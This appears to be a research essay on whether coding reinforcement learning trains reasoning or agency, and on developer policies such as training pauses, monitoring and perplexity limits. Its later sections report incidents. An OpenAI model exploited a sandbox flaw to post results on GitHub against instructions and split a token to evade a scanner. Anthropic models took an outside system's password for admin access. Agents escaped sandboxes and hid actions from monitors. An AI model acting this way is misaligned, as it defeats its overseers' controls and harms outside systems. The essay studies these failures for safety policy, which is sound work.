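If horizons have grown mainly because developers spend more on each task, neither kind of training accounts for all of the growth. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), looked for signs of this in a METR chart that shows how agents' horizons grow as they spend more. He calculated an hourly cost by dividing the price of completing a task at a model's horizon by the hours the task takes a person.

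A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. At their cheapest, the agents ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, but they cost far more on tasks near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost about $350 an hour at its full horizon. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that rising expenditure explains part of METR's trend. He had only a handful of models, and METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that may have been too high.

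Ryan Greenblatt objects in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that bigger tasks naturally take more work. An agent can spend four times as much on a four-hour task as on a one-hour task without becoming more expensive relative to a person paid by the hour. He therefore counts as inference scaling only gains that raise an agent's cost as a fraction of the human cost, and he suspects that most progress in 2025 was not of this kind. His graphs illustrate the distinction with invented data, so they don't test that suspicion.

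Greenblatt's later criticism of METR's chart is more damaging to Ord's figures. In the online discussion of his post, he noted that METR's cost curves show what an agent had achieved when it was cut off early. An agent that knew it had only a dollar to spend might work differently and do better. The curves may therefore understate what agents can do on small budgets and exaggerate how much the horizon depends on spending.

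Prices for a fixed level of ability have also been falling by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year, according to Epoch AI. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to reach the same score in December, so extra spending on tokens can't explain the improvement.

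None of these cost figures separates thinking from acting. An agent working on the kernS bug might spend an extra dollar on a longer analysis of the function or on twenty more commands, and the total cost would be the same.

### Data that match the tasks

Another possibility is that models have simply practiced more of the pieces that make up software work. Suppose a task consists of n steps and an agent fails each one with probability p. If a single failure ruins the attempt, then:

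probability of success = (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has an independent chance p of failing at each step, it succeeds half the time on tasks of about 0.69 ÷ p steps. That is 34 steps when p is 2% and 69 when p is 1%. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon, so the horizon doubles at a steady pace as long as the failure rate halves at the same pace. A developer might achieve this by training on more of the situations that come up in software tasks, such as reading an error trace or finding the right configuration file, without making the model better at reasoning or at independent work in general.

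If this explanation is right, horizons should be long where training data are plentiful and short elsewhere. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those on its mostly software tasks, while horizons for visual computer work are 40 to 100 times shorter. This fits the explanation, but METR attributes the gap partly to poor perception, which is a different problem from lack of practice. Ritchie and colleagues' result counts against the explanation, since their model improved at software repair after training on office work. The formula is also too strict, because agents can recover from failed steps, and multi-turn training seems to improve recovery.

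### An invented example

Suppose we knew exactly what each kind of training had contributed to a model's horizon. In this invented example, the horizon has doubled six times, from two minutes to a little over two hours. Mathematics training alone would have produced one doubling, training with general tools such as web search one, and coding RL three. The last doubling needed mathematics and coding training together, perhaps because the model could only use its better reasoning on long jobs once it had learned to navigate a repository.

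The shared doubling makes the division awkward. If we imagine adding coding first, mathematics seems to bring two doublings, and if we add mathematics first, it seems to bring only one. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a jointly earned sum, deals with this by averaging over every order:

contribution of a group = average, over all orders of adding the groups, of (doublings once the group is in − doublings just before it was added)

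If we divide the training into reasoning and agency, mathematics counts as reasoning and general tool use as agency. The only open question is how to classify coding.

| Where coding RL goes | Reasoning's contribution if added first | If added second | Average | Share of six doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 5 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 5 | 83% |
| With agency | 1 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 1.5 | 25% |

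In the first row, reasoning training consists of mathematics and coding, which together produce five doublings. In the second, it consists only of mathematics, which is added after agency training has produced four doublings. The model, its training and its horizon are the same in both rows, so one analyst could truthfully report that reasoning training explains five-sixths of the growth and another that it explains a quarter.

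Counting minutes instead of doublings narrows the range, but reasoning's share would still be 74% if it includes coding and 39% if it doesn't. The shares change because the later doublings add far more minutes than the early ones.

The analysts could avoid the dispute by treating coding as a third category. The same method then attributes 1.5 doublings to mathematics, 1 to general tools and 3.5 to coding. This split is more informative than either row of the table, though it doesn't show what the model learned from coding.

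Thinking and feedback do sometimes interact. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding security flaws by predicting inputs, compares Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 at different levels of thinking, or "reasoning effort", with and without feedback. Each cell shows how many of 60 attempts succeeded.

| Reasoning effort | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 15 |
| Medium | 2 | 17 |
| High | 11 | 23 |

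Going from low effort without feedback to high effort with feedback added 19 successes. The Shapley method attributes 7.5 of them (39%) to effort and 11.5 to feedback. Going only to medium effort with feedback added 13 successes, none of which the method attributes to effort. These shares are fragile because a difference of two successes in 60 attempts could easily be chance, and they also depend on how much extra effort the analyst chooses to test.

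### Switching the thinking off

*SWE-Test* changed the settings of a finished model, which suggests a shortcut for dividing horizon growth. Many models let users turn thinking off, so an analyst could measure a model's horizon with thinking on and off and attribute the difference to reasoning.

The drop can be very large. In *SWE-AGILE* (2026), an agent with thinking disabled solved almost none of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, although it took 44 steps on average. With thinking enabled, it solved 12.4% in 26 steps when it kept all its earlier thoughts, and 15.8% in 16 steps when it kept only the current ones.

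Without thinking, the agent took more actions. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found the same thing in OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. On tasks that it solved at every setting, the model made 21.5 calls on average with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the run without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. Switching off thinking therefore changes agency as well as reasoning, because the model takes extra steps in place of the missing thought.

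Some of the drop may also come from a failure to follow the procedure. *SHERLOC* compares two Qwen models of the same size on searching for faulty code, one trained to think at length and one not. The thinking model found 74.0% of the locations and the non-thinking model found 10.2%, but 87% of the non-thinking model's attempts produced no valid answer. If those attempts scored zero, the rest averaged about 78%, slightly above the thinking model's overall figure. The valid attempts were probably on easier bugs, so the two models may not be equally good at searching. Still, much of the gap could come from the non-thinking model losing track of a long exchange with its tools. The models are also separate releases with different training, so comparing them is a poor substitute for turning thinking on and off in one model.

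One participant in an online discussion of METR's horizons claimed that thinking helps OpenAI's models on agentic software tasks but not Anthropic's. Later measurements suggest that the effect does not depend simply on the company. *PostTrainBench* (2026), in which agents train other language models, reports that of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 Codex-Max did best at medium effort, while GPT-5.3 Codex did better at high effort. GPT-5.1 Codex-Max used almost twice as many tokens at high effort and had to summarize its work more often, which may have hurt its performance.

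Sun and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and three OpenAI models. On Terminal-Bench, each model failed at least one task at its highest effort setting that it had solved at its lowest. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of the 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at the next setting up. However, Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, and a check with four runs found such reversals about as often as expected by chance, so these failures don't show that more thinking hurt performance.

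More thinking also changes what agents do. Sun and colleagues looked at Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both the lowest and highest effort settings they compared. The model averaged 6.6 verification steps per attempt at the lowest setting and 12.3 at the highest. Surge reports that multi-turn training taught the same habit of checking, so the effort setting changes behavior that people usually classify as agency.

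Higher effort also led to more copying on SWE-Bench Pro, where the project's history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol looked up the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Crediting the whole gain from extra thinking to reasoning would therefore count a good deal of copying as reasoning.

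The amount of thinking is also a poor guide to its importance. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) deleted earlier thoughts from a Kimi K3 agent's record and sampled its next action 16 times with and without them. On SWE-bench Verified, deleting all the earlier thoughts clearly shifted the next action at 25.0% of the turns tested. Deleting only the passages that another model had marked as needless shifted it at 3.0%, no more than their 5% threshold would produce by chance. Cutting 41% to 46% of the reasoning from running agents caused little loss of performance.

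### What the switch can't reveal

Even a clean comparison wouldn't show how much each kind of training contributed. If a chess player has to move at once, the drop in their play shows how much calculation helps during a game, but not whether they learned to calculate from books or from playing.

Comparing a model's horizon with thinking on and off can misjudge how much of it came from reasoning training. A model that practiced on the kernS bug with a terminal wrote thoughts before its commands, and the update reinforced both. If its horizon drops sharply when a user switches thinking off, the lost ability may have come from training that most developers call agentic. The comparison can also undercount reasoning training, because some of what a model gains from it can remain when thinking is off, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat 3.5 Sonnet without thinking. A model that always thought during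 training may also do badly without thinking just because the situation is unfamiliar.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models on 43 benchmarks without allowing any written reasoning. It estimates that leading models have a horizon of about three minutes, doubling about once a year. The gap between this figure and METR's much longer horizons can't be attributed to written reasoning alone, because the models had to give short answers immediately, which also rules out most long work with tools, and because the benchmarks are not METR's. The figure is useful for its intended purpose of finding out how much a model can work out where nobody can read its reasoning.

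### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find out what training caused, a developer has to vary it. The simplest design trains one copy of the same starting model on each combination of task subject and task format.

| | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Repair a bug from the files in the prompt | Repair the same bug with a terminal |
| Other subjects | Answer mathematics and science questions | Do web research or spreadsheet work |

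The two coding copies should train on the same bugs with the same hidden tests, so that only the interaction differs. All four copies also need some practice with tool calls beforehand, so that the multi-turn copies don't score higher just because they know the command format.

NVIDIA's rounds of repository training took roughly three times as long as those of its other kinds of reinforcement learning. With equal time on the same machines, a single-turn copy might therefore get about three times as many rounds as a multi-turn copy. With equal rounds, the multi-turn copy would use about three times as much computing. Either choice would skew the comparison, so the developer should run the coding pair once with equal computing and once with equal rounds, and see whether the result holds.

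The developer still can't measure gains that need two kinds of training at once, like the sixth doubling in the invented example, by comparing the four copies. That requires training copies on mixtures. Three kinds of training give eight combinations, counting the untouched model. Reinforcement learning results vary from run to run, so each of the other seven combinations needs repeating, and three runs of each makes 21. A copy trained on two kinds of task also gets more training in total, so the developer would want another copy that gets the same total on one kind.

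The developer should then test every copy on tasks from all four cells of the table. These should be tasks that none of the copies trained on and that skilled people have been timed doing. The developer could fit a horizon for each copy and report the gains in doublings. It should use the same tasks throughout, since METR's estimates for the same models changed when METR revised its task suite. It should also test at several turn budgets, because Zhu and colleagues' trained models looked better or worse than the untrained ones depending on the turn limit.

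The most informative result would be the gap on web research between the two copies trained on coding, since the interaction would be its most likely cause. If both copies improved on repository tasks and neither improved elsewhere, the similarity between the training data and the test tasks would explain the growth better than either reasoning or agency training.

The tests need to be large. At a success rate near 50%, two copies must differ by about six percentage points on 500 tasks, or about 15 on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, before chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing the copies task by task narrows these margins somewhat. Several of the disputed effects are smaller than these margins, including the 4.7 points that coding RL added on SWE-Bench Pro in Surge's experiment.

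### How close published work comes

Several experiments cover part of this design. Liu and colleagues compared the two formats only on school mathematics, with very little feedback. Kimi-Dev's four starting points show the effect of adding successive stages, but there was no matching copy trained in a terminal. Surge's coding and office-work experiments were both multi-turn and used models of very different sizes. Together AI's run with long thinking switched off comes closest to testing whether the two kinds of training depend on each other, but the company gave no figures for it.

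Combining these results would not reproduce the experiment, because the models, rewards and amounts of computing all differ. Ord points out that staff at the companies that train the largest models could easily do his analysis, since they have each reasoning model and the base model it started from.

A developer that trains in stages, as Zhipu AI does, could also measure the horizon after every stage with little extra work. But this would show each stage's contribution for only one order of training. In the invented example, with coding counted as agency, a developer that did the reasoning stage first would attribute one doubling to reasoning and five to agency. If it did the agentic stage first, it would attribute two to reasoning and four to agency. To learn how much the stages depend on each other, the developer would have to train the model a second time in the other order.

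## Could a developer advance reasoning and hold back agency when coding needs both?

Developers have to choose training tasks without waiting for an experiment that separates reasoning from agency. Several researchers have proposed ways to gain the benefits of capable AI without building systems that act on their own for long periods. These proposals are not mainly about coding, so a developer following one would have to work out what to do with tasks like the kernS bug.

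### What the proposals ask for

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to separate understanding from agency. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, compares today's AI training to that of an actor, who learns to imitate people and then to please them. He would prefer to train something like a psychologist, who tries to explain why people say what they say. This system, which he calls Scientist AI, would form hypotheses about how the world works and use them to give probable answers to questions. It would have no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, suggests using it to help researchers and to screen the actions of AI agents.

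A Scientist AI could explain why kernS crashes, or estimate how likely a repair is to pass the tests. It could also predict whether an agent's next command would do damage. Bengio says this takes a good understanding of consequences but no goals. A person or another program would do the editing. He counts programming among the areas where reasoning models overcame barriers he had expected to last for years, and he doesn't ask developers to give it up. But by agency he means goal-seeking, however many turns it takes, and he mentions reinforcement learning as one possible source of unintended goals. Even single-turn coding RL might therefore not meet his standard, since it rewards a model for getting a result.

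Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sees the main danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run AI. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, even if nobody could show that they had been careless. Developers of more limited systems, which he calls "Tool AI", would get some legal protection. A coding agent that works alone but only on software might qualify, because it lacks generality. A model that reasons about any subject but takes no actions might qualify too. Aguirre's plan therefore allows both kinds of training as long as they happen in separate models, but developers such as Zhipu AI train a single model on mathematics, code and web search.

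In *Reframing Superintelligence*, written before language models could do much programming, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to consist of many services with bounded tasks, with agents as one class of product among others. Reinforcement learning fits this scheme because a developer can use it to train focused skills and then combine them. A coding service might look like Wei and colleagues' pipeline, with each stage as a separate service. Drexler thought that automating research and development was the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, and that this path did not depend on agents. He did not offer his scheme as a way to slow AI down.

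A work-in-progress note from Forethought, a research organization, proposes limiting the automation of AI research. An international project would have a monopoly on training that both exceeds a threshold of computing power and aims at AI that could meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or create threats such as engineered pathogens. Companies could train anything else, and governments would pay for helpful abilities such as forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements between rivals. This plan would restrict coding more than the others would, because a model that can repair an algebra library can probably also repair a program that trains neural networks. For Forethought's purposes, it makes no difference whether the model does so in one answer or a hundred turns.

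These authors worry about different things, so a rule that addresses one concern may not address another. If Drexler is right that AI research can speed up without agents, a developer could hold back agency completely and still cause the acceleration that worries Forethought. Bengio would have non-agentic systems do AI research, because an agent with hidden goals could plant weaknesses in its successors. That might make the research safer but wouldn't slow it down.

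### Removing coding from reinforcement learning

A developer's most drastic option is to leave coding out of reinforcement learning altogether and keep mathematics and science. The model would lose a large supply of checkable practice tasks, along with gains like those Wei and colleagues found in predicting what a program does.

The model would still gain coding ability and agency in other ways. In the daVinci-Dev experiments, a raw model became a capable agent only by imitating another model's recorded attempts, and Surge's training on office work improved software repair even though it included no software tasks. To prevent this, the developer would also have to drop imitation of agents and training on office work, which would restrict agent training in general.

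The rule would hold back agency more if every developer adopted it than if one company did so alone, because good examples to imitate would become scarcer. The recorded attempts, for instance, came from Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6, which presumably owed some of its skill to coding RL.

### Keeping the bugs and removing the terminal

A developer could instead train only on the single-turn version of kernS. The model would still practice reasoning, but it would get little or no training in recovering from failed tests and none in writing and running its own checks.

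Fine-tuning makes agency hard to withhold, because a few thousand recorded attempts can turn a model that writes single answers into a working agent. This is true even without Moonshot AI's 48-fold saving in agent examples, which did not hold up with better examples. Simply placing the model in a loop with a terminal is less of a problem, because Kimi-Dev needed examples to become a good agent.

A developer can therefore hold back agency only while it controls who can fine-tune the model. Forethought lists fine-tuning by third parties as one of two main weaknesses in its own plan. Bengio likewise warns that anyone can fine-tune away the safety training of a model whose parameters are public. A company that keeps its parameters private and refuses fine-tuning on agent transcripts could keep to single-turn coding for some time. If it published the model, others could do that fine-tuning themselves.

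### Capping the length of training attempts

A developer could limit a model to, say, 30 turns, so that it practices with a terminal without being rewarded for very long independent work. The limit may reduce the model's ability only slightly, since Golubev and colleagues saw little improvement when they doubled their turn limit.

But a cap that barely reduces ability may also do little to hold back agency. Surge's model seemed to improve on builds much longer than anything in its training, although that could be chance. The turn-budget experiments by Zhu and colleagues provide little evidence on this, because even their mixed-budget training included some attempts of nearly full length. A developer would need to know how a model trained under a strict cap performs far beyond that cap, and none of these studies tested that.

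A cap on turns alone would also be inadequate, because a model can use one turn to start a script that runs for hours. A user can restart the model every 30 turns with a summary of its progress, much as Cursor's training does when the text grows too long. The developer would have to limit turns, tokens, running time and restarts.

Holding back agency could also make a model less safe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long attempts, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. A model that has practiced only short attempts could be more likely to forget a restriction on the second day of a job. Capping the length of attempts in training therefore makes sense only if the developer sets a similar cap when the model is used.

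### Training fully and limiting use

Another approach is to train the model on everything and then restrict its tools, its internet access or the length of its sessions. The developer loses almost nothing in training and can relax the limits later. But anyone who gets around the limits has a fully trained agent.

OpenAI built a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods, used it to disprove a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and gave some staff limited access. The model often kept trying when its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) blocked it, whereas earlier models had stopped. In a test on speeding up the training of a small language model, OpenAI told it to post results only to Slack, the company's chat system, although the public benchmark's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then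 posted its result publicly on GitHub.

In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them while its program was running. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence does not. It paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole session and can interrupt it. It then recreated some situations where the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

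Limits on customers also don't prevent accidents before release. Hindustan Times' 2026 report, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, describes four Anthropic models that reached outside computer systems during security evaluations, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, because a testing partner had left internet access on. One of them, working on an impossible task, kept going until it found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organization's system. A developer who chooses this line has to apply it to its own tests and training runs, where the model is least restricted and often most persistent.

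### Allowing agency only in software

A developer could also train a model to work independently for long periods on code but only to answer questions about everything else. The developer could still sell coding agents, and the model would resemble Aguirre's autonomous system of limited scope.

The transfer experiments make it doubtful that the limit would hold. In *SkyRL-Agent*, training on repositories improved performance on web tasks, and in Jose and Stastny's experiment, a model that had learned to game programming tests also behaved differently in a simulated trading job. But transfer seems to weaken as tasks become less like the training, so a coding agent might still be poor at running a laboratory.

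A bigger problem is that a model can use a terminal for more than writing software. If the terminal has internet access, the same commands that download a Python package can send messages or attack a server. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models. Cutting off the internet would have done more to prevent that than restricting the models to programming tasks.

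Forethought's proposal is almost the opposite. It might permit an agent that runs a shop for a month, but it would stop companies from building one that runs machine-learning experiments for that long. A developer worried mainly that AI will speed up AI research would restrict agency in software first.

### What developers held back in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training or internal use of models.

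| When | Company | What stopped | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | OpenAI | Staff access to the long-running model | Misbehavior that staff had seen |
| July | OpenAI | Running its leading models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | Access to tools |
| Summer, announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The model's capability and purpose |
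| Announced around 1 September | Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning | The riskiness of the environment |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | The model's capability |
| November to January | Anthropic | The start of pre-training for its next model | The state of its security and alignment work |

Neither company needed to decide whether a task trained reasoning or agency. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reviewed its paused work item by item and restored each part when it met new security requirements. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking ability, monitoring covers all use with tools. Detectors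 inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of an alert, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers.

These rules divide coding exercises in an unusual way. OpenAI requires stronger isolation whenever a program runs code written by a model. The requirement covers a single-turn kernS exercise if the grader runs the repair, but not Wei and colleagues' version, where the grader only compares text. But the single-turn exercise gives the model no tools, so the monitoring rule might not apply to it.

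Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused some AI training after its own models took unauthorized actions on the internet. Anthropic said it had stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Mills and Sabin (2026) point out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safeguards were followed.

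OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The new environments have no internet access, and OpenAI tested them by having teams of agents try to break out. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no trivial route to the internet that agents could also hide from its monitors.

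METR and Redwood Research had separately reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

OpenAI has thus settled for now on full training inside a closed environment, removing internet access but keeping the terminal. The agents that found the holes in its defenses needed strong programming skills, and a developer that gave up coding RL might not have had such agents.

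### The money

Holding back coding agents would cost developers income. In the filing that Hindustan Times describes, Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Companies such as Cursor and Cognition are even more exposed because coding tools are their main business.

The delays so far seem to have been manageable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a programmer skeptical of Anthropic's motives, notes that the company released new models in September and November while postponing its next training run. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the delay, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The longer wait before releasing its Mythos model, from February to June, probably hurt the company more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company gave up much of a lead of several months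 by waiting.

The stricter lines would cost developers more than these cases suggest. A developer that postpones a training run can keep selling its existing products, but a ban on agency training would eventually remove the product. Forethought expects companies to accept its limits because they could still make large profits from AI that cannot do AI research. That argument is weakest for coding agents, because the profitable skill and the restricted skill overlap heavily.

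### The research

Coding agents are also the systems most likely to automate AI research. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that AI models now write 80% of Anthropic's code. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there produced eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

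Because coding needs both reasoning and agency, people with opposite priorities have reasons to object to a plan that favors reasoning over agency. A developer will object that giving up coding agents means falling behind rivals who keep them. A critic of the developers will object that a plan with an exception for coding still allows what speeds up research most. Limiting models to single-turn coding wouldn't fully address the critic's objection, because a model that can explain why an experiment failed speeds up research even if a person types the commands.

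Anthropic has tried to limit this use of its models directly. As a first step, it will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The law would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He rejects a complete halt because he thinks it is infeasible, would let authoritarian states get ahead, and would delay great benefits.

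The rule restricts one use of a model regardless of how the model was trained, but it still requires separating restricted research from exempt work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work is exempt. A better system for running long experiments could help both kinds of research. Outside evaluators such as METR, which agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, could check the company's decisions, but they would need a definition of exempt work to check against.

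### Is a short delay worth having?

Amodei replies to those who want more that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work immediately on its successor. He also claims, according to The Straits Times, that the six weeks or more Anthropic added before its next pre-training run helped the company move staff to security and fix over 18,000 problems in its systems.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for argument's sake, that the dangerous point is six model generations away. Six waits of 14 days under the voluntary rule would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would total 12 to 18 months. The law would therefore matter far more. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because the previous model and the human researchers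 keep working during each wait.

The same reasoning applies to the five lines for training. A rule that forces someone to collect agent examples and fine-tune a model does delay them, but perhaps by only weeks if they are a skilled team. The value of the delay depends on whether anyone uses it, as Anthropic says it did, to fix things that would otherwise have stayed broken.

### Do measured limits escape the labels?

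Many of these difficulties come from trying to predict what a kind of training will teach. A developer could instead measure what the model can do and stop at a fixed level. Forethought suggests something similar, with regular audits during large training runs and outside supervisors inside the company. The author compares such a law to the one against fraud, which courts enforce although nobody can list every form of it. A reader replied that it would be hard to draw a clear line for AI that can meaningfully do AI research, and asked for a definition.

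The most specific recent proposal uses a measure that has nothing to do with tasks. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to agree on limits they would not cross until they could monitor AI systems better. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

log-perplexity = −(average, over the tokens of a test text, of the log of each token's probability under the model)

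Lower values mean better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open mathematical problems, all on its internal code. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, those values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about 50%. He did not set a first limit or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

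Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that the figures aren't comparable between companies, because Anthropic's models divide words into more tokens. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of 25%. If one model treats the word as a single token, its log-perplexity is 1.39. If the other splits the word into two tokens, its average per token is 0.69, although its prediction is equally good. Developers could correct for this by averaging over characters, but they would still need a shared test text.

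The more serious weakness for coding RL, as Pachocki acknowledges in the post, is that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity. Surge's coding tasks made Kimi better at hard command-line jobs but probably had little effect on how well it predicts ordinary text. A perplexity limit avoids the argument about whether that was reasoning training or agency training only because it doesn't detect the improvement. Pachocki also proposes "other measurements", and a limit on coding RL would have to rely mostly on those.

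Tests of ability do detect such gains, whatever the developer calls the training. If a developer agreed to stop when a model could finish a week of machine-learning research unaided, the limit would apply whether the ability came from training on mathematics, single-turn repairs or terminal work. Reliable tests would use several turn budgets and harnesses, since both change the results. The testers should also fine-tune a copy of the model on some agent examples first, because a model that fails as an agent today may need only a few thousand demonstrations to succeed. The developer would also have to set the limit at a level existing tests can measure, and METR's current tasks become unreliable above 16 hours.

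Choosing the tests still raises part of the old dispute over reasoning and agency. A time horizon on software tasks measures reasoning and persistence together, so a limit on it would stop a model that reasons better as well as one that works more independently. A developer could add tests of behavior, such as whether a model respects a blocked action late in a long session. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that these would catch problems that ability tests miss. But behavior tests are newer, and OpenAI built its own only after existing tests had missed the model's problems.

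Measured limits let a developer set a rule without first deciding whether coding RL trains reasoning or agency, and they are harder to evade by renaming a training stage. But they don't provide a way to improve reasoning without increasing agency. If coding RL increases both, as most of the experiments suggest, a developer who reaches the limit on independent action will have to either stop training that also improves reasoning or continue it with tighter restrictions on tools and time.
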